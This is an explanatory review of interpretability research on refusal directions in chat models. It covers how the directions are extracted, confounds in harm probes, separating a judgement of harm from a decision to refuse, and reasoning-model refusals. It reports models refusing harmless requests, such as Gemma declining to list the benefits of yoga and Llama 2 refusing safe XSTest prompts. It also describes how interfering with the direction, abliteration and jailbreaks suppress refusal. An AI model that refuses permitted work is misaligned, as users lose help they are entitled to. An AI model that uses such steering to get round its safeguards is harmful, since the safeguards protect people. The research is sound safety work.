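Arditi and colleagues set the pattern for this comparison in 2024, using 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They randomly sampled 128 harmful instructions from the AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023 datasets, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. For validation, they used another 32 of each, taking the harmful ones from HarmBench.

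The printed harmful and harmless samples ask for different kinds of things. Three of the five harmful instructions ask for a guide, a tutorial or step-by-step instructions, for example on cheating in online exams. None of the five harmless ones does; they include a request for a Memorial Day speech and a question about how much sleep people need.

The researchers computed a difference in mean activations for each post-instruction token in each layer. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate directions. They tested how strongly each candidate affected refusal on the validation prompts, and rejected those that changed the model's responses to harmless prompts in other ways. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might represent only the first word of a refusal. In nine of the 13 models, the best candidate came from the last token before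 the reply.

The validation and test sets included a prompt only if the model's likely behaviour matched the prompt's label. Harmful prompts were dropped if the total probability of opening words typical of a refusal was below one half, and harmless prompts if it was above. Harm and refusal therefore always occurred together in the remaining prompts, so comparing those prompts can't separate the two.

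Adding the chosen direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because it "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Interfering with the direction made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction mediates refusal in all 13 models. They call the paper an "existence proof" and leave open what the direction represents.

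One of their experiments suggests that the direction represents refusal rather than harmfulness. They measured activation along the direction in a small Qwen model on harmful requests that it refused, then measured it again after appending a string of characters that makes the model answer. The activation fell to about the level of harmless prompts, even though the requests were as harmful as before, while a random string of the same length left it high. But the string that makes the model answer also shifted the attention of several important heads away from the request and towards itself. This would weaken all the information those heads normally carry from the request to the final token, including its topic and harmfulness. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the direction represents refusal, harmfulness or something else about the request, and it covers only one string and one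 model.

Researchers were still using the recipe in 2026. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, compared 450 AdvBench prompts with 450 Alpaca prompts at the last token. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, again at the last token before the reply. *INSEP* (2026), which studies a defence against tampering with refusal, compared Alpaca with harmless sets much closer to the harmful prompts and kept Alpaca.

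The resulting direction is clearly related to safety. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) used the original prompt sets and selection procedure to find the refusal direction, then compared it with steering vectors for unrelated traits such as sycophancy. In five of six models, a vector's similarity to the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in how much the vector changed the success of a simple jailbreak. In the smallest model, it accounted for 2%.

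### What the subtraction leaves in

Suppose an activation has four coordinates: harm, refusal, topic and request form. Topic means the subject matter that harmful prompts tend to share, such as weapons and crime. Suppose also that the harmful prompts average $(1, 1, 3, 1)$. The table shows what is left after subtracting the average of each of three different harmless sets.

| Harmless set | Its average | Difference in means |
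|---|---|---|
| Everyday instructions | (0, 0, 0, 0.5) | (1, 1, 3, 0.5) |
| Harmless requests on the same topics | (0, 0, 3, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses | (0, 1, 3, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |

With everyday instructions, harm and refusal make up only a small share of the squared length of the difference:

$$\frac{1^2 + 1^2}{1^2 + 1^2 + 3^2 + 0.5^2} = \frac{2}{11.25} \approx 18\%$$

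Topic makes up 80% of the difference that a harmful-versus-harmless comparison picks out. If the harmless prompts match the harmful ones in topic and form, the two sets differ only in harm and in whether the model refuses. If the matched harmless prompts are also ones that the model wrongly refuses, it refuses both sets, so only harm is left.

The three differences point in clearly different directions:

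| Pair of directions | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday and topic-matched | 0.42 | 65° |
| Everyday and wrongly refused | 0.30 | 73° |
| Topic-matched and wrongly refused | 0.71 | 45° |

All three directions are differences in means between harmful and harmless prompts, so a researcher could call any of them a refusal direction, even though the one from wrongly refused prompts contains no refusal.

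The everyday direction also gives misleading scores. Put 0 at the everyday average and 1 at the harmful average, and take a question about the history of a bombing, which the model answers. Its coordinates are $(0, 0, 3, 1)$, and it scores

$$\frac{3 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 0.5}{11.25} \approx 0.82$$

A harmful request on an unusual subject, $(1, 1, 0, 1)$, scores only 0.20 even though the model refuses it. A classifier with a cutoff halfway between the two averages would misclassify both prompts. The two prompts score 0 and 1 along the topic-matched direction, measured from the topic-matched average.

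The size of the topic coordinate is made up. Averaging over harmful prompts on many subjects would shrink it, because a request about fraud and one about explosives have less in common than two requests about explosives. Features in a real model also may not be at right angles. The model's representation of weapons might overlap with its representation of harm, in which case removing one would remove part of the other.

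No choice of harmless prompts can isolate refusal as long as they are less harmful than the prompts they are compared with, because the difference will also include harm. Isolating refusal requires comparing harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmful prompts that it answers. According to *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), Zhao and colleagues used such prompts and located harm mainly at the last token of the request and refusal at the tokens after it.

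### Probes that learned the wrong difference

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found errors of this kind in real probes. They trained probes to separate harmful prompts from everyday ones, using the last layer's activation at the last token in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections.

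A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, without using a language model, did nearly as well as the probes. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. The probes' high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that they used anything beyond vocabulary.

Wang and colleagues trained probes to separate Alpaca from one of two harmful collections, ForbiddenQuestions and BeaverTailsEval. Performance fell sharply on harmful prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench. Across seven models, the probes classified between 0% and 43% of these prompts as harmful. Phrasing may partly explain the drop. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench and Alpaca consist mostly of commands, so a probe could separate ForbiddenQuestions from Alpaca quite well by classifying commands as harmless.

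To test the role of phrasing, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something benign and keep the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". These prompts are harmless, but the probes classified only 8% to 37% of them correctly. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless versions of two collections, and accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

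| Test prompts | Correct answer | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the training collections | Harmful or harmless | Above 98% |
| Harmful prompts with benign content swapped in | Harmless | 8–37% |
| The same benign prompts, paraphrased | Harmless | 83–100% |
| Safe prompts from XSTest | Harmless | 20–60% |

The last row tests vocabulary instead of sentence structure. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types. They include innocent uses of violent words, figures of speech, requests for definitions and questions about historical events. Its 200 unsafe prompts use similar alarming words. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts as harmful.

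The problem appeared across layers and types of classifier. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, reached 94% to 98% on the original collections and did just as badly elsewhere. Logistic regression and a small neural network also failed on the prompts with benign content. Probes on base models, which have had no training to refuse, reached over 99% on the original collections, so a model doesn't need refusal training to represent whatever those probes detected.

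A probe can give phrasing a lot of weight even if it contributes little to the difference in means. Linear discriminant analysis, a classic method for separating two groups, shows why. If the features vary independently, it gives each one the weight

$$w = \frac{\text{difference between the two averages}}{\text{variance within the groups}}$$

In the example with four coordinates, suppose every harmful prompt is a request and half of the everyday ones are. Request form then has a variance of 0 in one group and 0.25 in the other, which averages to 0.125, so its weight in the probe is $0.5/0.125 = 4$. If topic has a variance of 9 within each group, its weight is $3/9 \approx 0.33$. Request form supplied only 2% of the squared length of the difference in means, but its weight per unit in the probe is twelve times that of topic. A probe and a difference in means can therefore pick out different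 features from the same two sets of prompts.

Differences in means can also pick up a confound. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) deliberately built one into their training prompts. About 95% of the harmful prompts used role-play, hypothetical scenarios or similar framing, while 95% of the harmless ones were direct requests. For Gemma 2B, the difference in means classified 94.7% of test prompts correctly when they followed the same pattern, 69.3% when both styles were equally common in each class, and 44.0% when the pattern was reversed. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on the reversed pattern was 24% or lower.

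### What the failures say about the model

The experiments show what probes learn from this contrast, but they don't establish that language models represent the form of a request but not its harmfulness. Phrasing and vocabulary were enough to classify the training prompts almost perfectly, so a probe could reach high accuracy without using any representation of harm. The same activations may still contain other information, including whether a request is harmful.

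Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations in two dimensions and found that the harmful prompts clustered with their benign versions. They concluded that structure influences the representations more than meaning does. That may be true, but their method, principal component analysis, finds the directions along which the data vary most. A smaller difference between the activations for harmful and benign prompts could be consistent across every pair and still not show up in the plot.

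They think the models do understand harm. When they asked three models directly whether prompts were safe, the answers were 96.5% to 100% correct. But they used the original collections, on which word counts also do well, rather than the versions with benign content, so this test has the same weakness as the one they criticise.

A better test would be whether the models answer the question about bread. If a model refuses the bomb question but answers the bread question, the activations that determine the first word of its reply must differ between the two questions in a way that matters for refusal. The difference might not lie along a single direction or represent harm as such, but if a probe failed to find it, the failure would be due to the probe's limitations.

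Changing the contrast while keeping the model the same gives more direct evidence. Karlekar and colleagues trained a classifier to find a direction common to both prompt styles, with a separate correction for each style. In Gemma 2B, the common direction classified 81.5% of the reversed test prompts correctly, compared with 44.0% for the difference in means. Both methods used the same training prompts and activations, so the difference in means missed information that was already there. The new method required each training prompt to be labeled by style, so someone had to identify the confound first.

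Work on prompt injection, where text hidden in a web page or document is meant to give a model new instructions, has produced a similar result. Researchers usually train detection probes on data where the clean examples differ from the attacks in position or content. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) adds a clean twin for certain attacks, with the same surrounding text but no injected instruction. This cut false alarms on such twins from 59% to 17% for the same type of classifier. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) similarly describes harmless "hard negatives", such as a request to explain how a past data breach happened, that resemble cyberattack requests.

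Matching the vocabulary also helps, but it doesn't remove every shortcut. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest itself, where both classes contain alarming words. On types of XSTest prompt not seen in training, the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one. The activations therefore contained useful information that the text-only classifiers missed.

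The margin was between 0.03 and 0.20 on 2,474 prompts from other sources. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sound harmful but aren't, so Tsatsos concludes that they partly detect the appearance of harm. XSTest is small and its prompts come in a few recognisable types, so a probe trained on it could still learn wording patterns specific to that dataset.

### Harm against grammar

A forum study from 2026 varied harm and grammatical form separately, using 20 groups of four short texts. One group contains a request for a tutorial on making a bomb, the same request about a candle, a statement about what bombs are, and a matching statement about candles. The study scored all 80 texts along a refusal direction in nine models, from DistilGPT-2 (82 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 8B.

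The study measured the effect of each factor by partial eta squared:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{\text{variation due to the factor}}{\text{variation due to the factor} + \text{unexplained variation}}$$

Grammatical form averaged 0.638 and harmful content 0.083. Form had a statistically significant effect in all nine models, and content in five of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the bomb request scored 0.944 and the candle request 0.957, a difference far smaller than the typical gap between requests and statements.

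The design is good because it can separate two properties that the usual comparison may mix together. But the author extracted the direction from 15 pairs of stock reply phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", instead of the standard harmful and harmless requests. The author also averaged activations over all the tokens in a text, while Arditi and colleagues read them just before the reply. Several of the models were base models, which rarely refuse.

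The contrast between requests and statements also has limited relevance to the standard recipe. AdvBench and Alpaca both consist mainly of requests, so a direction computed from them can't reflect much of that contrast, though it could reflect finer differences in form, such as how-to requests versus other kinds. Changing a request to a statement may also change more than grammar, because it leaves the model nothing to refuse.

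The author tried to remove the influence of form with a second direction, based on 20 pairs of requests that differed only in content. Form still scored 0.613 and content 0.006. The low content score may reflect the extraction method rather than the lack of a single direction for harm. The author used the first principal component of the pairs' differences, which is the line along which those differences vary most. Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average difference, which removes what the pairs have in common.

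For example, suppose two pairs have differences of $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$, where the first coordinate is harm and the second is some accident of wording. The average is $(1, 0)$, which contains only harm. Subtracting it leaves $(0, 2)$ and $(0, -2)$, so the first principal component captures only wording. If the software subtracted the average in this study, it would have removed most of the shared harm signal, which a difference in means would have kept. The same 80 texts would make a useful test of the standard direction, with activations read at the standard position.

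### Why a purer contrast may not steer better

Matching the harmless set to the harmful one may not give a better direction, even if topic and phrasing contaminate the standard one. In *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, Petrov (2026) reports that in one small model a topic-matched harmless set yielded a direction with no measurable effect on refusal, while an unmatched set yielded an effective one. One small model can't show that this is typical, but it could happen for several reasons.

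The differences in topic and form that seem to contaminate an everyday comparison may be part of what causes refusal. Adding the everyday difference $(1, 1, 3, 0.5)$ to an activation moves harm and refusal exactly as much as adding the matched difference $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, but it also moves topic and form. If a model treats dangerous-sounding subjects as a reason to refuse, the change in topic will produce more refusals. The original Llama 2 chat model seems to work partly in this way, since it refused nearly all the XSTest prompts with a harmless setting such as a video game. In such a model, topic confounds a search for harm but is also one of the real causes of refusal.

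A given sampling error changes the direction of a small difference more than that of a large one. In the example, the matched difference has a length of 1.41 and the everyday difference has a length of 3.35. If sampling a limited number of prompts adds an error of length 1 at right angles to each, the matched direction turns by 35° and the everyday direction by 17°. Close pairs may have less random variation, however, because much of it cancels in the subtraction. Matching therefore makes the estimate more reliable if it reduces the noise by a larger factor than the signal, and less reliable if it does the opposite.

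A pure direction can also represent the wrong stage of the process. Suppose a model represents harm early and then uses it to set a separate refusal signal, which determines the reply. Adding the pure harm direction $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ before the model sets that signal could cause a refusal. Adding it afterwards would not change the reply, even though the direction might still classify prompts perfectly at that stage.

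Karlekar and colleagues measured both uses of a direction on 400 prompts from WildGuard, which they had not used for training. Half of the prompts were harmful. After intervening on Gemma 2B with each direction, they calculated the ratio of the likelihood of the opening that fits the prompt (a refusal for a harmful request, compliance for a harmless one) to the likelihood of the opposite opening. A lower ratio means a larger change in behaviour.

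| Direction | Accuracy at telling harmful from harmless | Likelihood ratio after intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, with selection by effect on refusal | 50.0% | 0.016 |
| Plain difference in means | 65.2% | 0.018 |
| Logistic regression probe | 65.7% | 0.348 |
| Direction common to both prompt styles | 79.7% | 0.011 |

The direction from the standard recipe was no better than chance at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, but it strongly changed the model's behaviour. It may still contain information about harm, because a classifier's accuracy also depends on its cutoff. If the cutoff puts every prompt on the same side, accuracy on a balanced set will be exactly 50%, even when harmful prompts score higher on average.

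In the two middle rows, the difference in means and the probe classified prompts about equally well, but the ratio for the probe was nearly twenty times higher. How well a direction separates prompts is therefore a poor guide to how strongly it affects replies. The two can still improve together, since the direction common to both styles (last row) was the best of the four on both measures.

Arditi and colleagues chose their direction by its effect on refusal, so that effect is expected. They compared candidates from different layers and tokens, but every candidate came from the same two sets of prompts. If topic separates those sets throughout the model, every candidate contains some topic information, and choosing the most effective one won't remove it. The steering results show that something in the direction causes refusal, but they don't show how much of the direction is needed for that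 effect, or whether the part that matters represents harm, the decision to refuse, or a subject the model has learned to avoid.

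## Can a model's judgement of harm be told apart from its decision to refuse?

A model might first judge that a question about building a bomb is harmful, then use that judgement to decide to refuse. Or it might have learned to begin with "Sorry" after certain kinds of text, without judging harm at all. Comparing refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones can't show which is true, because harm and refusal change together.

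Suppose some coordinate of the activations averages 5 on refused harmful prompts and 1 on answered harmless ones. Harm could account for the whole gap of 4, refusal could, or both could contribute. Testing more prompts of the same two kinds would give a more precise estimate of the gap, but it wouldn't show how much of the gap comes from each.

### Four kinds of prompt

To divide the gap, researchers need prompts for which harm and refusal come apart.

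| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | A: "How do I make a bomb?" | B: a harmful request that the model answers |
| **Harmless** | C: the Minecraft question, if the model refuses it | D: "How do I make a cake?" |

Let each letter also stand for the average activation in its cell. In the simplest model, harm adds an amount $h$ to a starting value $b$, and refusal adds $r$:

$$A = b + h + r, \quad B = b + h, \quad C = b + r, \quad D = b$$

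| Comparison | Difference | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| A − D | $h + r$ | Neither |
| A − B | $r$ | Refusal, among harmful prompts |
| C − D | $r$ | Refusal, among harmless prompts |
| A − C | $h$ | Harm, among refused prompts |
| B − D | $h$ | Harm, among answered prompts |

The design gives two estimates of each factor's effect, so researchers can check whether they agree. Suppose A = 5, B = 4, C = 2 and D = 1. Refusal then contributes 1 by either estimate (A − B or C − D), and harm contributes 3 (A − C or B − D). If C were 4 instead, refusal would contribute 1 among harmful prompts and 3 among harmless ones, so no single number would describe its effect.

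Cells B and C are harder to fill because they mostly contain the model's mistakes. Researchers often discard such prompts, as Arditi and colleagues did for their validation set. The subtractions also require the prompts in different cells to be alike in every other way, which is hard to arrange.

### Where the mismatched prompts fall

Zhao and colleagues filled all four cells for chat models from the Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They read activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole input, which is the final template token before the reply. The model can use the full request at either position. The researchers chose these positions because the models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request were missing, which suggested that refusal sometimes forms at those tokens.

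At each position, they averaged the activations for refused harmful prompts (cell A) and for answered harmless prompts (cell D). They then checked which average each mismatched prompt was closer to. One version of their measure uses cosine similarity:

$$s = \cos(x, \mu_A) - \cos(x, \mu_D)$$

Here $x$ is the activation for a mismatched prompt and the two $\mu$ are the averages. A positive score means that $x$ is closer to the average for the refused harmful prompts.

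| Position | Harmful but answered | Harmless but refused | The grouping follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | Closer to A | Closer to D | Harm |
| Last token of the input | Closer to D | Closer to A | Refusal |

The mismatched prompts switch groups between the two positions. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring tokens, but only the last token of the request grouped both kinds of mismatched prompt by harm in all the models.

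This is good evidence that the two positions carry different information, but the information at the end of the request is not necessarily about harm. Harmful requests that the model answers may share subject matter with the ones it refuses, and that alone could put them on the same side. The refused harmless prompts are some evidence against this explanation, since models often refuse such prompts because they contain alarming words, yet these prompts were on the harmless side.

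Reading the activation at a single token also creates a possible confound. The activation partly encodes the token itself, so if harmful requests more often end in a full stop and harmless ones in a question mark, the punctuation could separate them.

### Asking the model about harm

Zhao and colleagues define the *harmfulness direction* as the average activation for harmful instructions minus the average for harmless ones, both at the last token of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1. This low similarity is weak evidence that the model represents harmfulness and refusal as separate concepts, because a model could represent the same concept along different directions at different tokens.

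Steering also doesn't immediately separate them, since adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests. A harmfulness direction should cause these refusals if the model uses its judgement of harm to decide whether to refuse, but so should a second refusal direction.

The researchers therefore designed a *reply inversion* test, in which recognising harm calls for an affirmative word. They put the user's request into a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with a cake and a bomb:

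| Request | Direction added | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | Harmfulness | No | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Refusal | No | No |
| Make a bomb | Harmfulness, reversed | Certainly | No |
| Make a bomb | Refusal | Certainly | No |

The harmfulness direction makes the model refuse an ordinary request but answer "Certainly" to this question. It could have both effects by making the request seem harmful, but not by only making negative words more likely.

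Steering along the refusal direction led to "No" for both requests. If that direction had represented harm, the answer about the bomb would have stayed "Certainly", so the two directions do different things. The researchers also conclude that steering along the refusal direction generally leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. The cake result is weaker evidence for that, because "No" is both the right answer for a cake and the kind of word the refusal direction promotes. If the model had started to judge the cake harmful, a strong enough push towards "No" would have hidden the change.

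A forum reader pointed out that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. In reply, Zhao and colleagues confirmed that the "refusal rate" they report for this test is the rate of "No" answers. They suggested that the direction may work shallowly, by prompting words that usually express refusal. They said that if the question didn't ask for one of two words, the model could sometimes decline to answer and sometimes say something like "No". The name "refusal direction" may therefore overstate what this test detects.

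### Are the answered prompts just milder?

The harmful requests that a model answers may be less harmful than the ones it refuses. Comparing cells A and B would then measure severity as well as refusal.

Suppose the average answered harmless prompt is at 0 on a scale of harm, the average refused harmful prompt is at 1, and the model refuses anything above 0.7. It would answer a mildly harmful request at 0.6, which is closer to 1 than to 0. Mildness can therefore explain why answered harmful prompts fall on the harmful side at the end of the request.

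A cutoff of 0.7 can't also explain the harmless prompts that the model refuses. They would have to score above 0.7, but they tend to score below 0.5, on the harmless side. If the model refused purely by this score, refused harmless prompts would score higher than answered harmful ones wherever the cutoff was, but they tend to score lower.

Zhao and colleagues note that the model could still change its judgement after the end of the request. The later token might also represent harm, and the model might be misjudging the mismatched prompts by then. Their reply inversion test is a fairly good answer to this, since a direction representing a revised judgement of harm should have kept the answer about the bomb at "Certainly".

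Jailbreaks are another check because they change the wording around a harmful request without making the request milder. In Zhao and colleagues' results, jailbreak prompts had low refusal readings overall, but some kinds kept high harmfulness readings. Their detector, Latent Guard, classifies requests by these harmfulness readings. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreak prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content. The harm signal doesn't persist under every jailbreak, though. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a way of training models to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions, describes jailbreaks as suppressing both before the reply begins.

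Researchers can also keep the prompts the same and change the model, which rules out milder prompts as an explanation for the results. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on its harmfulness readings. But the study's project page reports little change in the refusal readings either, even though the fine-tuning reversed the models' behaviour. In those models, the refusal reading no longer matched what the model did, so it can't be the decision itself.

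Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, made a similar comparison with 150 small models. They pretrained three models separately on each of 25 datasets, then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in different orders. They measured how often each version failed to refuse each of 3,212 harmful jailbreak prompts. These rates had an average correlation of 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run, but 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data. A prompt's severity is the same for every model, so it could explain much of the agreement between models, but not why one model answers a prompt that another refuses.

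They also checked whether refusal readings followed these differences. For 72 pairs of models from different runs on the same data, they compared each model's reading along its own refusal direction with its refusal rate. At the last token of the input in a late layer, the model with the higher reading on a prompt tended to refuse that prompt more often (correlation 0.575, after correction for measurement noise). At the earlier template tokens, the correlation was at most 0.23.

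Each refusal direction came from the usual comparison of harmful prompts with everyday ones, but here both models received the same prompt, so its topic, wording and severity couldn't have caused the difference. The models might still have differed in how harmful they judged the prompt to be.

### Harm without refusal, refusal without harm

Researchers can also study harm separately from refusal by using a model that hasn't yet learned to refuse. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an exploratory post, extracted directions from versions of the open Olmo model saved at different stages of training. Steering the finished chat model with directions from late in pretraining had a modest effect of the expected kind, and directions from any stage of post-training worked much better. This fits the idea that a model represents something like harm first and later learns to refuse in response to it.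 But the later directions may work better because they contain refusal, or because they come from a model more like the finished one.

To study refusal without harm, researchers can use questions that a model declines because it lacks the facts. Son and colleagues compared such refusals with safety refusals in 213 groups of four matched prompts. In one worked example, every prompt asks how to find a phone number:

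| | Refused: a number for... | Answered: a number for... |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge pair | A character in a novel | The Library of Congress |
| Safety pair | A named person in the user's building | The building's management office |

The knowledge pair compares a harmless refused prompt with a harmless answered one, which is C − D in the four-cell design. These refusals are correct, so the comparison doesn't rely on a model's mistakes. The safety pair is A − D, in which harm and refusal change together.

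Son and colleagues kept only the groups that all six models treated as intended. This left no harmful prompt that a model answered and no safety control that a model refused, so analysing the safety pairs alone cannot separate harm from refusal.

The researchers compared the two kinds of pair in Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and in a version of each with extra training in both kinds of refusal. For each kind of pair, they averaged the change in activation from the answered prompt to the refused one. The cosine similarity between the two average changes peaked at 0.699 to 0.794, depending on the model.

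To see what this could mean, suppose the safety change consists of refusal plus harm, $r + h$, and the knowledge change consists of refusal plus missing knowledge, $r + k$. If the three parts are at right angles and $h$ and $k$ have the same length, then

$$\cos = \frac{\lVert r \rVert^2}{\lVert r \rVert^2 + \lVert h \rVert^2}$$

A cosine of 0.75 would mean that refusal accounts for three quarters of the squared length of each change. This is only a rough guide, because real features may not be at right angles.

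The researchers also report that each change, scaled to length 1, has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the direction midway between the two. This sounds like stronger evidence than the cosine, but it follows from it. For a cosine $c$, the component is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + c}{2}}$$

which gives 0.92 for 0.699 and 0.95 for 0.794. Two directions at right angles would still score 0.71.

Some of the similarity may come from moving from an official target to an unofficial one, rather than from refusal. In the phone-number example, both refused prompts ask about an individual and both answered prompts ask about an institution. Other groups may have the same problem, because the researchers told the model that wrote the controls to prefer public institutions and the user's own records in both kinds of pair.

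Refusal probably still makes up a large part of the shared direction. In the final layer of a refusal-tuned Llama model, this direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret" over "sure" and "certainly". Steering with either direction generally made the refusal-tuned models refuse more of the control prompts, though the effect was weaker in Gemma. A second set of 125 matched examples, derived from XSTest, gave a cosine of 0.756 in Qwen3.5 9B, compared with 0.781 for the original set.

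Son and colleagues also trained probes on one kind of pair and tested them on the other. With two equally common classes, guessing would be right half the time.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge pairs | New knowledge pairs | 0.95–0.96 |
| Safety pairs | New safety pairs | 0.82–0.86 |
| Safety pairs | Knowledge pairs | 0.80–0.86 |
| Knowledge pairs | Safety pairs | 0.58–0.63 |

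The safety probes did almost as well on knowledge pairs, where neither prompt is harmful, as on new safety pairs. A probe that had learned only harm from the safety pairs would fail on the knowledge pairs, so the safety probes must rely largely on something else. Refusal is the obvious candidate, but any other difference that the controls share could also explain the result.

The researchers interpret the poor transfer from knowledge to safety as a sign that knowledge refusals depend more on features specific to them. The poor transfer could also come from the probe itself. If made-up names separate the knowledge pairs almost perfectly, a probe will put most of its weight on them, even when refusal is just as strong in the same activations. It will then do badly on safety pairs, which contain no made-up names. The asymmetry therefore shows which features each probe used, but not how strongly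 refusal is present in the activations for each kind of prompt.

Son and colleagues describe refusal as "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model commits to refusing through a shared component and its last layers add the reason, such as missing knowledge or a safety rule. This doesn't rule out that the model judges harm before it refuses, because Son and colleagues read activations only at the last token of the input, where Zhao and colleagues found that prompts group by whether the model refuses them. The model could have judged harm at an earlier token, and the late layers might then be preparing the wording of the explanation.

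### The same request, refused and answered

Researchers can use reasoning models to keep the request the same while the outcome changes. These models write a passage of reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they reply. Because they pick words with some randomness, the same request can produce different chains of thought, some ending in refusal and others in an answer.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) generated five chains of thought for each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, and up to five replies from each chain. An automated judge scored the replies from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. The table gives the average standard deviation of these scores, first across all replies to a prompt and then among replies that share a chain of thought.

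| Model | Same prompt | Same prompt and chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The drop in standard deviation suggests that the chain of thought affects whether the model refuses, but some of the drop would appear even if the chain had no effect. If one reply in 25 scores 1 and the rest score 0, the standard deviation across all 25 is 0.196. When those replies are grouped into five chains of five, the standard deviation is 0.4 in the chain containing the reply that scored 1 and 0 in the other four, so the average within chains is 0.08.

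Individual prompts give clearer evidence. For one request about identity theft, the ten replies from each of the distilled Llama model's five chains of thought all got the same score, and the scores for the five chains were 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. Chance variation between replies can't plausibly produce that pattern.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for when the outcome became settled. For each model, they took 32 prompts whose outcome depended heavily on the chain of thought. They cut the chains off after each sentence and let the model continue ten times from each cut. In the distilled Llama model, the first sentence often settled the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became settled more gradually.

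For the identity-theft request, the average score over 15 continuations was 0.00 after an opening sentence that described someone else asking the question, and 0.98 after one that treated the question as the model's own puzzle. The request was the same both times, so neither its severity nor its topic can explain the difference. But the two openings describe the situation differently, and the model may have judged the request less harmful after one of them, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the decision to refuse from the judgement of harm.

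When the researchers extracted refusal directions, they no longer held the prompt fixed. They computed two directions for each model:

- For the prompt direction, they compared prompts that the model refused at least 80% of the time with prompts that it answered at least 80% of the time. They averaged activations over the template tokens after the prompt.
- For the chain-of-thought direction, they compared chains whose replies were all refusals with chains whose replies were all compliant. They averaged activations over every token in the chain.

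They sorted the chains by outcome without pairing them by prompt, so the refused and answered groups can still differ in topic and severity. Suppose a model always refuses 45 of 100 prompts, always answers another 45, and refuses the remaining 10 half the time. If each prompt is sampled equally often, 90% of the refused chains come from the 45 prompts the model always refuses, and these have no answered chain for the same prompt.

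The two directions generally had low cosine similarity. To compare their effects, the researchers intervened on each direction and measured the average compliance score on 24 prompts that all four models normally refuse. In the distilled Llama model, the score was 0.89 with the chain-of-thought direction and 0.29 with the prompt direction. In the other three models, the prompt direction had the larger effect, by 0.04 to 0.11. For GPT-OSS-20B, that gap is hard to interpret because 40% of its outputs with the prompt direction never finished and counted as 0.

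The choice of contrast case may have caused some of these differences, but the tokens changed too, and so did the layers. The researchers used layers 15 to 17 for the prompt directions and layers 19 to 23 for the chain-of-thought directions. A cleaner comparison would use only prompts with both outcomes, subtract the average answered chain from the average refused chain for each prompt, and then average those differences:

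$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mu_i^{\text{refused}} - \mu_i^{\text{answered}}\right)$$

Here $i$ runs over the $n$ prompts. Anything the model represents identically in both kinds of chain, such as a fixed topic, would cancel. Reading the activations early in the chain would also matter, because by the end of a refused chain the model has often written that it must refuse, and the direction could simply reflect those words.

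## Is refusal one direction or many?

Every refusal direction comes from a comparison, so the number of directions researchers find depends partly on the comparisons they make. They have given three main answers.

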